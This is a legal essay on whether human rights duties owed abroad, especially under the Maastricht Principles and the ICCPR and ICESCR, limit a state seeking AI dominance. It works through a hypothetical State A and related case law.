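# Human rights law and duties to people abroad as limits on national AI dominance

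## The duties states owe on human rights, and what AI dominance would involve

International human rights law consists of the treaties and customary rules that set out what states owe to individual people. Most of it covers how a government treats the people it governs. A state must not torture its prisoners, must give them fair trials, and must work towards health care and schooling for everyone who lives there. A state with a very large lead in artificial intelligence (AI) would strain that arrangement, because many of the people whose lives it changed would live abroad and have no vote in its decisions. Lawyers call a state's duty regarding the rights of people outside its territory an extraterritorial obligation. The dispute over how far such obligations go predates the current AI race. *The Routledge Handbook on Extraterritorial Human Rights Obligations* (Gibney, Erdem Türkelli and colleagues,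 2022) includes chapters on surveillance, arms exports, economic sanctions, access to medicines and cross-border pollution, and most of these issues have a close counterpart in AI.

### Where the duties come from

The starting point is the United Nations Charter of 1945. Article 55 commits the organisation to promote universal respect for human rights, and in article 56 the member states pledge to act, jointly and separately, towards that end. The pledge binds the United States and China like every other member. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, advised in 1971 that South Africa's apartheid rule in Namibia violated the Charter's purposes and principles, so the Charter's human rights language has some legal force. But apartheid was an easy case, and articles 55 and 56 are too general to settle on their own whether a government may let a machine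 read a foreigner's email.

In 1948 the UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, a list of rights meant as a common standard and not as a treaty. Drafts of two binding treaties reached the Assembly in 1954, and it adopted both and opened them for signature in December 1966. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) covers rights including life, liberty, privacy, expression and fair trial. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (ICESCR) covers rights to work, food, health and education, and to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. Its preamble refers to "the obligation of States under the Charter" to promote human rights, which suggests that the drafters saw the Charter pledge as more than an aspiration. The ICCPR came into force on 23 March 1976, three months after the thirty-fifth state joined.

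Europe, the Americas and Africa also have regional conventions, each with its own court. Neither the United States nor China is a party to any of them, so a judgment from the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg can influence an argument about either country but cannot bind it. The remaining source is custom, which consists of rules that arise from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it. Custom binds even states that have signed no treaty. It certainly includes the bans on torture, slavery and genocide, but whether it covers privacy or health, and in what form, is much less certain.

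These sources differ in legal force, and much of the writing on duties abroad relies on the weaker ones. A treaty binds the states that have ratified it, on the terms they accepted. Custom has the same formal rank and binds more states, but its content is harder to prove, so lawyers prefer treaties in practice. A few customary rules, including the ban on torture, override any treaty that conflicts with them. An ICJ judgment binds only the states in that case, though the Court rarely abandons its earlier reasoning. The Court also gives advisory opinions when UN bodies ask for them. These bind nobody, but governments still find them awkward to ignore.

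Treaty bodies are the expert committees that monitor each human rights treaty. The Human Rights Committee monitors the ICCPR, and the advocacy group ISHR, in *The Human Rights Committee, Hong Kong and Macau's reviews*, calls it "quasi-judicial" because a binding treaty created it. These committees publish their interpretations of the treaties in general comments, which carry weight but are not binding. In 2010, in a case between Guinea and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the ICJ wrote that it should give "great weight" to the Human Rights Committee's interpretations. In 2021, in a case between Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, it declined to follow a different committee on the meaning of "national origin". Governments are also selective about which of the committees' suggestions they follow. China's State Council Information Office, in its *National Human Rights Action Plan of China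 (2026-2030)* (2026), undertakes to carry out treaty bodies' suggestions where they are "reasonable and feasible in the Chinese context".

Principles that experts draft on their own initiative carry the least legal weight. The most common example is the 2011 Maastricht Principles, which cover states' duties abroad on economic and social rights. No state negotiated or signed them, and they are persuasive only to the extent that they restate existing law.

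### Respect, protect, fulfil

The philosopher Henry Shue argued in 1980 that every basic right creates duties to avoid depriving people of it, to protect them from others who would, and to help those who have lost it. UN bodies adopted a version of this as states' duties to respect, protect and fulfil human rights.

To respect a right is to refrain from violating it. A police force fails to respect freedom of assembly if it runs face recognition on a lawful march to list people to arrest. To protect a right is to stop others from violating it, which in AI mostly means regulating companies. In a five-year plan, China's State Council Information Office promises stronger systems for registering algorithms and assessing their safety, so that AI does not discriminate. To fulfil a right is to help people enjoy it, and the Office also promises to expand telemedicine and bring digital and intelligent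 tools into diagnosis. These measures illustrate the duties, but they are for people in China, and a five-year plan is poor evidence of what a government will do.

The distinction between respecting and fulfilling a right matters more abroad than at home. Respecting a right takes restraint, while fulfilling it takes money and staff. A state might owe foreigners only restraint, so the phrase "human rights duties abroad" is vague unless the specific duties are named.

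### The two meanings of jurisdiction

Lawyers use "jurisdiction" in two senses, and arguments about AI and human rights go wrong when they switch between them.

In general international law, jurisdiction is a state's right to make and enforce law. A state has this right over its own territory and, within limits, over its citizens abroad and some foreign conduct. American export rules, for example, forbid some factories outside the United States from selling certain advanced chips to certain buyers if the chips were made with American technology. Whether the United States may impose such rules on a foreign company is a question of jurisdiction in this sense.

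In human rights treaties, jurisdiction is the relation a state must have with a person before it owes that person the treaty's rights. Under article 2(1) of the ICCPR, each party owes the rights to everyone "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". Outside a state's territory, jurisdiction usually rests on effective control, meaning physical power over a place or a person. The ICESCR has no comparable clause, and lawyers disagree about how far this omission extends states' duties to people abroad. Its article 2 refers to steps that states take "individually and through international assistance and co-operation".

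A state can have jurisdiction in one of these two senses without having it in the other. Suppose soldiers from one country cross a border without permission and seize a man. Their state has no lawful authority there, so it lacks jurisdiction in the law-making sense. But human rights courts have generally found that a person held this way falls within the captor state's jurisdiction for treaty purposes, so the state owes him humane treatment. Conversely, a state may tax a citizen who lives abroad without having to protect her from the local police. A state can therefore be right that it has no jurisdiction over another country and still owe duties to people there.

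### What the United States and China have ratified

Jurisdiction under a treaty matters only if the state has joined the treaty. A state signs a treaty to show that it intends to join, and is bound by it once it ratifies. Most states have ratified both Covenants. A note on the *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* in the United Nations' legal library listed 161 parties to the ICCPR and 158 to the ICESCR in June 2008, and a later United Nations status list shows 173 for the ICCPR. The two leading AI states have each ratified only one of the Covenants, the United States the ICCPR and China the ICESCR.

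| | ICCPR (civil and political rights) | ICESCR (economic, social and cultural rights) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Signed 5 October 1977, ratified 8 June 1992 | Signed 5 October 1977, not ratified |
| China | Signed 5 October 1998, not ratified | Signed 27 October 1997, ratified 27 March 2001 |

The dates for the ICESCR come from the Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, and the date China signed the ICCPR comes from *UN Treaty Bodies and China*, by Human Rights in China. The United States seems unlikely to ratify the ICESCR soon, as does China the ICCPR. In August 2025 the UN human rights office, OHCHR, reported in its *Compilation of information* (2025) on the United States that a UN committee had encouraged Washington to ratify the ICESCR. The OHCHR compilation on China for its review in early 2024 includes a similar appeal about the ICCPR. Beijing's plan for 2026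 to 2030 lists the treaties on which China's State Council Information Office expects reports, reviews or further implementation. The list includes the ICESCR and the conventions on torture, racial discrimination, children, women and disability, but not the ICCPR.

The table simplifies the legal position. A state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it still has some duties. According to Human Rights in China, China must act in good faith and not defeat the ICCPR's purpose. This duty is limited, and a signatory can perhaps end it. *Why China Should Unsign* cites the United States, which announced in 2002 that it would not join the treaty creating the International Criminal Court, although it had signed it. Once a state has ratified the ICCPR, withdrawing is very difficult and may be impossible. China's position also varies by place, because the ICCPR applies in Hong Kong and Macao, according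 to the United Nations' *Tables for UN Compilation on China* (2018).

The United States ratified the ICCPR with reservations and declarations, which the Human Rights Committee has asked it to reconsider, according to OHCHR. Under one declaration, the covenant's main articles are not self-executing, so a person cannot sue directly on them in an American court. US relations with UN human rights bodies have also worsened. On 10 November 2026, ABC News carried an Associated Press report that the United States would be the first country to skip its periodic review altogether (*The US to become first nation to fully shun...*, 2026). The Human Rights Council, which runs that review, is a body of states often confused with the Human Rights Committee. Staying away from the Council does not release the United States from the ICCPR.

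Because the United States and China have ratified different treaties, different arguments apply to each. Privacy and life are ICCPR rights, so a treaty argument about AI surveillance or AI targeting applies to the United States but not to China, except in Hong Kong and Macao. A treaty argument based on the right to health or to the benefits of science applies only to China. A single rule for both must come from the UN Charter, customary law or a treaty both have ratified, such as the conventions against torture and racial discrimination.

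### AI dominance and State A

AI dominance is a lead in AI large enough that one state could impose its will on others. Leadership is a weaker thing, merely being ahead. A leading state has the best models and perhaps earns the most from them, while other countries buy access, copy the methods or do without. Under dominance, refusing the leading state's demands would cost other governments more than they could bear, because it could disable their power grids or defeat their armed forces, or because their economies had come to run on systems it could switch off. ("Dominance" is also the declared aim of the American AI Action Plan of 2025, where the word need not mean a lead as large as that.)

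No benchmark score marks the point at which a lead in AI becomes dominance. A two-year lead might give a state little leverage over a country with nuclear weapons and its own industry, while a lead of a few months might be decisive if the best system could build its successor faster than rivals could copy it. States may never achieve dominance, but the legal questions still arise because the steps they take towards it affect people abroad.

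An imaginary country, State A, helps to keep those steps separate. It is home to the companies that train the most capable AI systems and to much of the industry that supplies their chips. It has ratified both Covenants without reservations. This binds it more tightly than the United States or China, so if the Covenants do not impose a duty on State A, they do not impose it on either of those countries. State A does four things.

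State A builds frontier AI, the most capable general systems of the day. Private firms on its territory do most of the work, with its encouragement. Then thieves copy a model and use it to shut down hospitals in State B, or the developers lose control of it. State A wanted neither. Must it protect people in State B from dangers that begin on its own territory? If so, how much care does it owe them when experts disagree about how likely the disaster is?

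State A uses AI on people abroad. Its intelligence service uses a model to read the private messages of everyone in State B, which it could never have hired enough analysts to do, and its air force uses another to pick out targets there. State A sends no soldiers into the country. The question is whether exercising this kind of power at a distance, over people State A does not hold and in a place it does not occupy, brings them within its jurisdiction in the treaty sense.

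State A also bans exports of advanced chips and closes its best models to foreign users. As a result, a hospital in State C loses a diagnostic system its doctors depended on. Do patients in State C have any claim to what another country's firms invented? If not, does the law treat withdrawing a service they already rely on differently from never offering it?

In the last case, State A holds an overwhelming lead but spies on nobody and threatens nobody. Everyone knows what it could do, though, and State B's ministers begin to clear their bills with State A's ambassador before parliament votes. Can merely possessing that much power break a rule of international law? The closest right is self-determination, which opens both Covenants and entitles peoples to "freely determine their political status". States already disagree about its scope. When Bangladesh joined the ICESCR in 1998, it declared,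 according to the Verdragenbank, that the right applies in the historical context of colonial rule, foreign domination, occupation and similar situations. France, Germany and Sweden objected that this added conditions which the law does not contain. Even Bangladesh's narrower reading covers "foreign domination", which the declaration did not define.

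## The view that duties reach everyone a state foreseeably affects

On one view of human rights law, State A has duties to anyone, anywhere, whose rights it foreseeably affects. Suppose a patient in State B dies because thieves shut down her hospital with a stolen AI model. On this view, it does not matter that she never met an official of State A or that none of its soldiers ever entered her country. State A's authorities could have foreseen the danger and had the power to reduce it, so they had a duty to her to try. Most defenders of the view are lawyers who work on poverty, food, water and health, and they believe the law is out of date. The article *Human rights norms for a globalized world* describes an "accountability gap" between the wide influence of states and the way the law defines their responsibility.

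These lawyers were thinking of mines, dams, loans and trade agreements, not AI. But the view fits State A well, because State A affects foreigners mostly through what it does at home.

### The moral argument

Angela Müller grounds states' duties to distant strangers in the universality and equality of human rights. The rights are universal because people have them as human beings, whatever their nationality. They are equal because a life in State B counts for as much as a life in State A. If a government must stop a factory from poisoning a river because people drink from it, it has the same reason to protect people who drink from the river across the border. Protecting only those on its own side would treat the others' lives as worth less.

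The usual reply is that universality settles who has rights but not who has the duties. Every child has a right to schooling, but it does not follow that Norway owes a school to every child in Peru. Governments also have a special relation to the people they tax, police and can imprison, which plausibly explains why they owe those people a health service. The reply is sound, but it mainly limits duties to help. Parents who may feed their own children first still may not poison the neighbours' children. The appeal to a special relation is also awkward for State A, since foreigners would bear some of the risks of its AI programme without a vote on whether it goes ahead. The moral argument therefore makes a strong case for restraint by State A and a much weaker one for aid, though the lawyers who turned it into rules wanted both.

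### The Maastricht Principles

The fullest statement of these duties is the International Commission of Jurists' *Maastricht Principles on Extraterritorial Obligations of States* (2012), which contains 44 principles. Forty experts adopted the text on 28 September 2011 at a meeting convened by Maastricht University and the Commission. (The Commission is an organisation of lawyers, unconnected to the International Court of Justice.) According to CRIN's *ESCR*, a notice from a children's rights network, the experts met for three days and considered four years of legal analysis. They included Olivier De Schutter, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on the right to food, and staff of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. Two were sitting members of the committee that monitors the ICESCR, and two were former members. All signed as individuals.

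Six of the drafters (De Schutter, Eide and colleagues, 2012) then explained the text and cited authority for it in *Commentary to the Maastricht Principles on Extraterritorial Obligations of States*. They often read the Principles more narrowly than the wording suggests, and the difference matters for AI.

Principle 8 defines extraterritorial obligations as duties covering anything a state does or fails to do, at home or abroad, that affects rights outside its territory. The definition also includes "obligations of a global character" to cooperate in realising human rights everywhere.

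Principle 9 sets out when the duties arise. Any one of three grounds is enough:

- **Control.** The state exercises authority or effective control over a situation, lawfully or not. State A would meet this test if its agents held a man in a cell in State B.
- **Foreseeable effects.** What the state does, or fails to do, has foreseeable effects on economic, social and cultural rights, inside or outside its territory. The attack on the hospital would come in here.
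- **Decisive influence.** The state is in a position to exercise decisive influence, or to take measures, to realise those rights abroad. State A might be in that position if its companies supplied most of the world's diagnostic software.

Lawyers agree that control over people abroad can give a state duties to them, and disagree only about how much control is needed. The view reaches further because it also counts foreseeable effects, which is why most of its opponents reject it. De Schutter and colleagues limit this ground to cases where the authorities knew, or should have known, that their conduct would have "substantial" effects on rights in another territory. Principle 9 does not use the word "substantial". They add that a state need not answer for every remote consequence, and they connect decisive influence mainly with duties of assistance and cooperation.

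Principle 9 had to be narrowed somewhat, because its literal wording attaches all three kinds of duty (to respect, protect and fulfil) to each of the three grounds. One foreseeable effect on a clinic abroad might then oblige State A to help run the clinic. The drafters reject that reading and write that no state is responsible for ensuring the rights of every person in the world.

### State A plans a training run

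Suppose a company in State A plans to train a model with far more computing power than anyone has used before. The government has offered the company land, electricity and a defence contract, and officials expect the model to be very good at breaking into computer systems.

Under Principle 9, State A would already have duties to people in State B, even though nobody could yet name the people at risk. Its officials have been told what the model will probably be able to do, and they know that people steal valuable software. Avoiding this information would not have helped them, because the test covers what they should have known. State A would therefore first have to investigate who abroad could get hurt, and how.

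Principle 13 sets the main limit on the run itself: "States must desist from acts and omissions that create a real risk" of impairing economic, social and cultural rights abroad. De Schutter and colleagues take the meaning of "real risk" from a World Trade Organization dispute over beef from hormone-treated cattle. The Appellate Body distinguished ascertainable risks from the uncertainty that always remains because science can never prove a substance completely safe. The drafters add that "real" describes how probable the harm is, not how severe it is.

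On the drafters' reading, the scale of a disaster does not help make it a "real" risk, which has an odd result for AI. Theft of the model is fairly likely, and its consequences would be grave but limited. A loss of control that kills millions may be much less likely, and experts disagree widely about the odds. To count, it has to be a genuine possibility, just as a power cut would. Principle 13 probably does not apply if the only argument is that nobody can rule out such a loss of control, but the danger would be hard to dismiss as theoretical if the engineers who build the system put the chance at one in a hundred.

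Under the last sentence of Principle 13, once a risk is real, uncertainty about its potential impacts does not justify State A's conduct. De Schutter and colleagues connect this with the precautionary principle, the idea that scientific uncertainty does not excuse inaction against serious or irreversible harm. So State A could not defend the training run by saying that nobody can predict what a new model will do. It also could not simply blame the thieves, because the drafters hold a state responsible for a violation it could have foreseen, even if someone else's act came in between.

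Principle 13 covers too much. A capable new model will foreseeably put some translators and call-centre workers abroad out of work, and the rights it protects include work and an adequate standard of living. If State A must desist from anything that creates such a risk, with no weighing of benefits, then a good deal of ordinary trade policy is also unlawful. The drafters' word "substantial" helps only a little, since losing one's job is substantial. A more workable reading would let State A proceed if it first reduced the risk enough, by guarding the model against theft and testing it before release, and would stop the training run only if no safeguard could do that. This reading is milder than the text and close to due diligence, a duty to make the effort that can reasonably be expected.

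Principle 14 would require State A to assess the risks to people abroad beforehand, with public participation, to publish the results, and to use them to design safeguards and remedies. According to De Schutter and colleagues, affected people should be able to take part directly or through representatives. They also quote the International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, for the rule that the care a state must take grows with the hazard. Severity therefore matters under Principle 14, even though it does not help make a risk "real" under Principle 13.

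In practice, State A would consult people who run hospitals and power grids in State B before training began. It would have to consult them again as tests revealed what the model could do, because the duty to identify risks is ongoing. It would also need a plan for compensating victims. A frank public account of how someone might steal the model would help thieves, and Principle 14 has no exception for secrets. Consulting State B's government, the obvious representative of its people, could also be difficult because it may be a rival that wants the model for itself. But State A could summarise the sensitive parts and publish the rest, and Principle 14 is the one of the three Principles that it could start to follow immediately.

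Principle 14 also has some firmer legal support. In 2010, in a case between Argentina and Uruguay about pulp mills on a shared river, the International Court of Justice found that general international law may now require an environmental impact assessment when an industrial project risks significant harm across a border. Principle 14 extends this requirement to economic and social rights, which is a reasonable analogy but goes further than the Court did.

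### Companies, other governments and the duty to help

In this example a company trains the model, and De Schutter and colleagues accept that a state is not normally responsible for what private companies do. Even if State A supports the company generously, the company's conduct counts as State A's own only if State A controls that particular conduct or has given the company governmental powers. State A's responsibility for the hospital would therefore usually depend on its failure to regulate.

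Principles 24 and 25 require a state to regulate companies when the harm originates on its territory, when the company or its parent has its headquarters or substantial business there, or when there is some other reasonable link. If a laboratory had its headquarters in State A, its data centres in State D and its parent company in State E, all three states would have to regulate it. Principle 26 covers states that cannot regulate a company but can influence it, for example as a customer. It uses "should" where the neighbouring principles use "must".

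Under Principle 21, State A must not impair another state's ability to meet its human rights obligations, and must not knowingly help or coerce it to breach them. If State A used trade talks to make State C give up its power to inspect foreign AI systems in its hospitals, it might well violate the first rule. Coercion is harder to establish because the drafters adopt the International Law Commission's test, which requires that the weaker state had no effective choice. Showing that refusal would have harmed that state is not enough. Principle 22 adds limits on sanctions and embargoes.

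Principles 29 and 31 impose the most demanding duties on State A. States must help create international conditions in which everyone can enjoy these rights, and each must contribute in proportion to its economic, technical and technological capacities, its resources and its influence in international decisions. A state's duties would therefore grow with its lead in AI, and a state that had achieved AI dominance would owe more than any other.

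The legal support for that idea is weak, despite its appeal, as the drafters themselves show. De Schutter and colleagues report that the governments negotiating the ICESCR agreed cooperation was necessary but disagreed about whether anyone could claim it as a right, and never voted on the question. Decades later, when governments negotiated a complaints procedure for the covenant, some industrialised countries accepted a moral responsibility to cooperate but denied that the covenant created a legal one. Neither Principle 29 nor Principle 31 indicates how much State A would have to contribute.

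### What the treaty committees and the Inter-American Court have held

The strongest support for the Principles from a UN body is *General comment No. 24* (2017), on business activities, from the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. The committee relies on the ICESCR's lack of a general jurisdiction clause (only an article on primary schooling mentions jurisdiction) and on the reference to cooperation in article 2. It reasons that it would be contradictory to call for cooperation but let a state stay passive while a company based on its territory harmed people elsewhere. It also cites the pledge in the UN Charter to act for human rights and the customary rule that a state must not let its territory be used to damage another state.

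In the committee's view, states must therefore take reasonable measures to prevent such companies from violating rights abroad. A state breaches the covenant if it fails to take reasonable measures that could have prevented a violation it could reasonably have foreseen, even if it did not foresee it. The committee expects particular care over mining and oil because their risks are "well-documented". Anyone seeking the same treatment for frontier AI would have to produce comparable documentation of its risks.

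The general comment is narrower than Principle 9. The committee repeatedly ties the duty to companies that a state can control, so it does not say that foreseeable effects are enough on their own. This makes little difference for State A, since the company is on its territory. The comment is not binding, and of the two leading AI states, it concerns only China.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights gave the clearest statement of the idea that jurisdiction can rest on control over the source of harm rather than over the victim. Colombia had asked the Court how large infrastructure projects in the Greater Caribbean might affect the rights of people in other countries. In *Advisory Opinion OC-23/17* (2017), the Court answered that a person abroad comes within a state's jurisdiction if there is a causal link between an activity on the state's territory and the harm to that person's rights,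 and if the state has effective control over the activity. An article on the legal website Verfassungsblog (2026) describes this as the first ruling by an international human rights tribunal to base jurisdiction abroad on control over domestic activities. Siwior (2021) points out in *The Inter-American Court of Human Rights Advisory Opinion OC-23/17* that the judges regarded jurisdiction outside a state's territory as exceptional, so they did not mean it to cover every effect abroad.

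Chile and Colombia asked the Court for an opinion on the climate emergency, and it issued *Advisory Opinion AO-32/25* (2025), usually cited as OC-32/25. According to a summary by ELAW, a network of environmental lawyers, the Court again found jurisdiction where a causal link connects climate damage with violations of rights abroad. The Court also raised the level of effort it expects of states, which Celorio (2025), in *Advisory Opinion 32/25 on the Climate Emergency and Human Rights*, calls an "enhanced due diligence standard" and considers historic.

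Both opinions are advisory, and the American Convention, the main treaty they interpret, does not bind the United States or China. The 2025 opinion also interprets the American Declaration of 1948, which the Inter-American bodies apply to every member of the Organization of American States, including the United States, which has long maintained that the Declaration is not binding. In 2020 the Court applied part of its 2017 reasoning in a binding judgment, *Lhaka Honhat v Argentina*, but the indigenous communities in that case lived in Argentina, so the case raised no cross-border question.

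The nearest thing to a test case is *Sacchi v Argentina*. In 2019 sixteen children from several countries, among them Chiara Sacchi and Greta Thunberg, complained to the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child about Argentina, Brazil, France, Germany and Turkey. They argued that these states knew what climate change would do to children and had not cut their emissions enough. In 2021 the committee adopted the Inter-American Court's test. Children abroad fall within a state's jurisdiction, it held, when the state controls the sources of the emissions, its acts or omissions contribute to the harm, and it could reasonably have foreseen that harm. The committee also rejected the argument that a state escapes responsibility because many others have contributed to the same problem. (In *Duarte Agostinho*, in 2024, the European Court of Human Rights refused to take a similar step.)

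The committee still declared the children's complaint inadmissible, without deciding whether the five states had violated anyone's rights. The complaints procedure required the children to go first to the courts of the states they accused, and they had brought no cases there. They said that such cases would be slow, expensive and unlikely to succeed, but the committee held that doubts about success did not excuse them from trying. Patients in State B would likewise have to sue in State A first, possibly with no access to the evidence about how the thieves obtained the model.

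It is uncertain how well reasoning about emissions transfers to AI. Causation might be easier to prove, because climate change has billions of sources, while a cyberattack using a stolen model might involve only one model, one developer and one host state. Foreseeability could be harder to prove, because the committee in *Sacchi* could rely on decades of agreed climate science, and nothing similar exists for a loss of control over AI. A claim about theft would therefore have a better chance than one about loss of control.

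### Legal basis and the division of duties

Wouter Vandenhole, a law professor at Antwerp who had signed the Principles, discussed them in *Beyond territoriality* (2011), a column in the *Netherlands Quarterly of Human Rights*. Critics mainly complain that the Principles give little detail on their legal basis and leave unclear who owes what to whom.

The Commentary partly answers the complaint about legal basis by citing authority for nearly every point, but the quality of that authority varies. De Schutter and colleagues can cite the International Court of Justice, the Human Rights Committee and the regional courts for duties based on control. They have much less authority for duties based on foreseeable effects. They quote *Munaf v Romania*, in which the Human Rights Committee accepted that a state may be responsible as "a link in the causal chain" that leads to a violation in another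 jurisdiction. But the committee required the risk to be a "necessary and foreseeable" consequence, which is stricter than foreseeable alone, and the case concerned the handover of one man, not economic policy. The drafters themselves note that such statements concern particular treaties and do not define duties under general international law.

Much of the rest of the argument depends on the ICESCR's lack of a jurisdiction clause, which the drafters and the UN committee both treat as a sign that the duties have no territorial limit. But the clause may be missing because the treaty's authors assumed that each state would look after its own people. The International Court of Justice gave some support to this explanation in its 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory. It suggested that the covenant has no such clause because its rights are "essentially territorial",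 and then applied the covenant to land that Israel occupied. The opinion supports a duty based on control of territory, but does little to establish a duty to a patient whose hospital fails because of a decision in another country.

The Commentary also shows signs of haste. De Schutter and colleagues base the foreseeable-effects ground on duties to cooperate in their notes on Principle 3, but on what the authorities knew or should have known in their notes on Principle 9. They probably meant to cite Principle 8(b) in the earlier passage, but the error appears in both the advance version and the published article.

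The complaint about who owes what is much stronger for some duties than for others. State A's duty to respect rights does not have to be divided among states, because each can refrain from harming people abroad without waiting for the others. For the duty to protect, Principle 25 at least identifies the states with a sufficient link to the company. If three states have such a link, all three must act, and a court could work out their shares afterwards. But suppose that State C needs help to buy medical AI and twenty rich countries could pay. Under Principle 30 they should coordinate, and a failure to do so excuses none of them, but nothing in the text indicates whether State A owes half the money or a twentieth. De Schutter and colleagues answer that states can share these obligations and that none has to realise everyone's rights alone, which still leaves open how much State A must do.

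The drafters also leave unclear to whom a state owes the duty. They presume that a state owes its duties at least to the people whose rights it has the control, power or authority to ensure, and add that it also owes them to the international community as a whole. A patient in State B has a strong claim if State A's control over the company in its territory counts as control over her rights. If it does not, State A might have breached a duty to the international community and still owe her nothing that she could claim.

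### How governments have responded

Supporters regard the main question as settled. Five years after the adoption, they wrote in Maastricht University's *Human Rights Beyond Borders* that human rights obligations are "now well recognized to extend beyond borders". This is true where a state exercises control abroad, but doubtful where its actions only have effects there.

Governments have sometimes accepted similar language. In 2012 the states on the Human Rights Council endorsed guidelines on extreme poverty that include a duty to avoid creating a foreseeable risk to the rights of people living in poverty in other countries, and to assess the effects of policy abroad. The guidelines come close to Principles 13 and 14, and the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights cites them in its general comment. But they are not binding, and governments tend to accept more in guidelines than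 in treaties. The same is true of the General Assembly's 2009 resolution on the right to food, which De Schutter and colleagues also cite. It passed without a vote, and its wording is only that states "should make all efforts" to avoid harming the right to food elsewhere.

The committee also endorsed the Maastricht Principles, as a restatement of current law that contributes to its "progressive development". These descriptions are in tension, since a pure restatement would not develop the law. The committee's endorsement is also not fully independent, because some of its members had signed the Principles and De Schutter had joined the committee by the time it adopted the general comment.

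Other evidence goes against the Principles. In June 2011, three months before the Maastricht meeting, the Human Rights Council endorsed the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. According to their official commentary, human rights law does not generally require or forbid states to regulate what their companies do abroad, which is difficult to reconcile with Maastricht Principle 25. In March 2017, speaking on a resolution about the right to food, the United States told the Council that it accepted no reading of the resolution that would give states extraterritorial obligations.

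Some governments have nevertheless begun to implement part of the Principles. A 2017 French law requires the largest companies to identify and prevent serious human rights violations by their subsidiaries and suppliers, including those abroad. Laws like this show that a state can regulate its companies' conduct in other countries without sending anyone there. But they are weak evidence of a customary duty to do so, since France could have passed the law simply because it thought it was good policy.

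## The view that duties stop where territory and control stop

On the narrower view, a state owes human rights duties only to people on its territory and people abroad whom it controls. If State A's agents hold a man in a cell in State B, State A must treat him humanely. But if thieves steal an AI model from State A and use it to shut down a hospital in State B, State A owes nothing under a human rights treaty to a patient who dies as a result. Any claim she has would be against State B, which governs her and could have made its hospitals harder to attack. About thirty European governments have defended a version of this view in court. The United States defends a stricter version, on which State A owes nothing under the ICCPR even to the man in the cell.

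### The case for a limit

Treaties bind states because states agree to them, including the clause on whom the treaty protects. An early draft of the European Convention on Human Rights covered "all persons residing within their territories", while the final text covers everyone "within their jurisdiction". According to the European Court of Human Rights' climate change decision in *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024), the drafters changed the wording because they found residence too restrictive and too open to differing national definitions. They were thinking of visitors and others who were present without being residents, not of the whole world. If judges later drop the jurisdiction limit, they impose a duty that no parliament approved.

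Defenders also point out that securing people's rights takes police, inspectors and courts. State A can order a hospital in its own capital to keep backups, but it has no authority to give that order in State B, and trying to enforce one there would violate State B's sovereignty. This is a good argument against requiring State A to protect or fulfil rights in State B, but a poor one against requiring it to respect them, since State A needs no authority in State B to refrain from attacking its hospitals.

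The last argument is that a test based on effects has no obvious stopping point. When a large country raises interest rates or ends a farm subsidy, some people abroad lose their jobs. If such effects were enough, nearly every state would owe treaty duties to nearly everyone, and a farmer in Kenya would have claims against dozens of governments she had never dealt with. Supporters of the effects test reply that only substantial and foreseeable effects count, but a large country's economic policies often have such effects.

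### "Within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction"

Article 2(1) of the ICCPR requires a state to "respect" and to "ensure" the covenant's rights for people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The American government long treated this wording as clear, but its own lawyer later found two ambiguities in it.

The view depends partly on the word "and" in Article 2(1) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which covers individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". If "and" joins two requirements, a person must be both inside the state's territory and under its jurisdiction, so a prisoner at a military base abroad has no rights under the covenant. If it joins two groups, belonging to either is enough. The first reading is more natural English, but it fits badly with the rest of the treaty. Article 12, for instance, protects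 a person's right to enter their own country, and the people who most need that right are abroad.

The other ambiguity is whether the territorial limit applies to both "respect" and "ensure." A state might have to ensure rights only at home, which takes laws and officials, but respect them wherever it acts.

The American reading dates from March 1995, when Conrad Harper, then the State Department's legal adviser, answered a question from the Human Rights Committee. Harper said the covenant "was not regarded as having extraterritorial application" because article 2 covered only people who were both within a state's territory and subject to its jurisdiction. Harper added that the drafters had voted to include the words "within its territory" to limit the duties in this way. The United States called the conclusion "inescapable" in submissions in 2005 and 2007.

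The drafting history supports Harper less than this suggests. Eleanor Roosevelt, who presided over the drafting, did want a territorial limit. But as Lawfare recounts, she worried that the United States might have to pass laws guaranteeing the rights of people in occupied Germany and Japan against their own governments. That is a reason to limit the duty to ensure rights, but it has little to do with whether American soldiers could torture a German.

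Harold Koh, legal adviser at the State Department under President Obama, concluded in the department's *Memorandum Opinion on the Geographic Scope of the International Covenant* (2010) that the 1995 reading was "no longer tenable". He pointed out that it implied the states which wrote the covenant had not meant it to stop them from torturing people abroad, even people wholly in their power. Koh would have applied the duty to respect rights wherever a state exercises "authority or effective control over the person or context at issue", and kept the duty to ensure rights limited to people who are both within the state's territory and subject to its jurisdiction.

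Koh's reading would protect the man in the cell but not the patient. Thieves attacked her hospital, and State A failed to stop them. Protecting people from third parties is part of the duty to ensure their rights, which Koh limited to a state's own territory. The words "or context" are vague enough for a lawyer to argue that State A controlled the context in which the model was stolen, but this would undo the distinction Koh was trying to draw.

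The government did not adopt Koh's view. In March 2014, the month the *New York Times* revealed his memorandum, the United States again told the Committee that the covenant applies only to people both within its territory and jurisdiction, according to a *Times* report quoted by MintPress News. A post on Just Security argued that Koh had still influenced how the government reports to the Committee. If so, the effect did not last. In the State Department's *Fifth periodic report submitted by the United States of America* (2021), the government wrote that it "has not changed its position", and it applied that position even to people aboard American ships on the high seas. It also denied that the covenant requires states to exercise due diligence against foreseeable threats from private persons and companies. This denial matters at least as much for AI, since private companies build most frontier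 models. On the American reading, the ICCPR would not require the United States to protect even Americans from a careless developer.

The report reached the UN Human Rights Committee on 15 January 2021, days before a change of administration, but the next administration kept the position. In its *Concluding observations on the fifth periodic report of the United States* (2023), the Committee regretted that the United States still held it, and cited its own decisions, the ICJ and state practice against it.

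The Committee's side of the argument dates from its 1981 decision in the case of Sergio López Burgos, a trade unionist whom Uruguayan agents kidnapped in Buenos Aires. It held that it would be unconscionable to let a state commit violations on another state's territory that it could not commit on its own. In its non-binding General Comment 31, from 2004, the Committee wrote that a state owes the covenant's rights to anyone within its "power or effective control", even outside its territory, including people in the power of its forces abroad.

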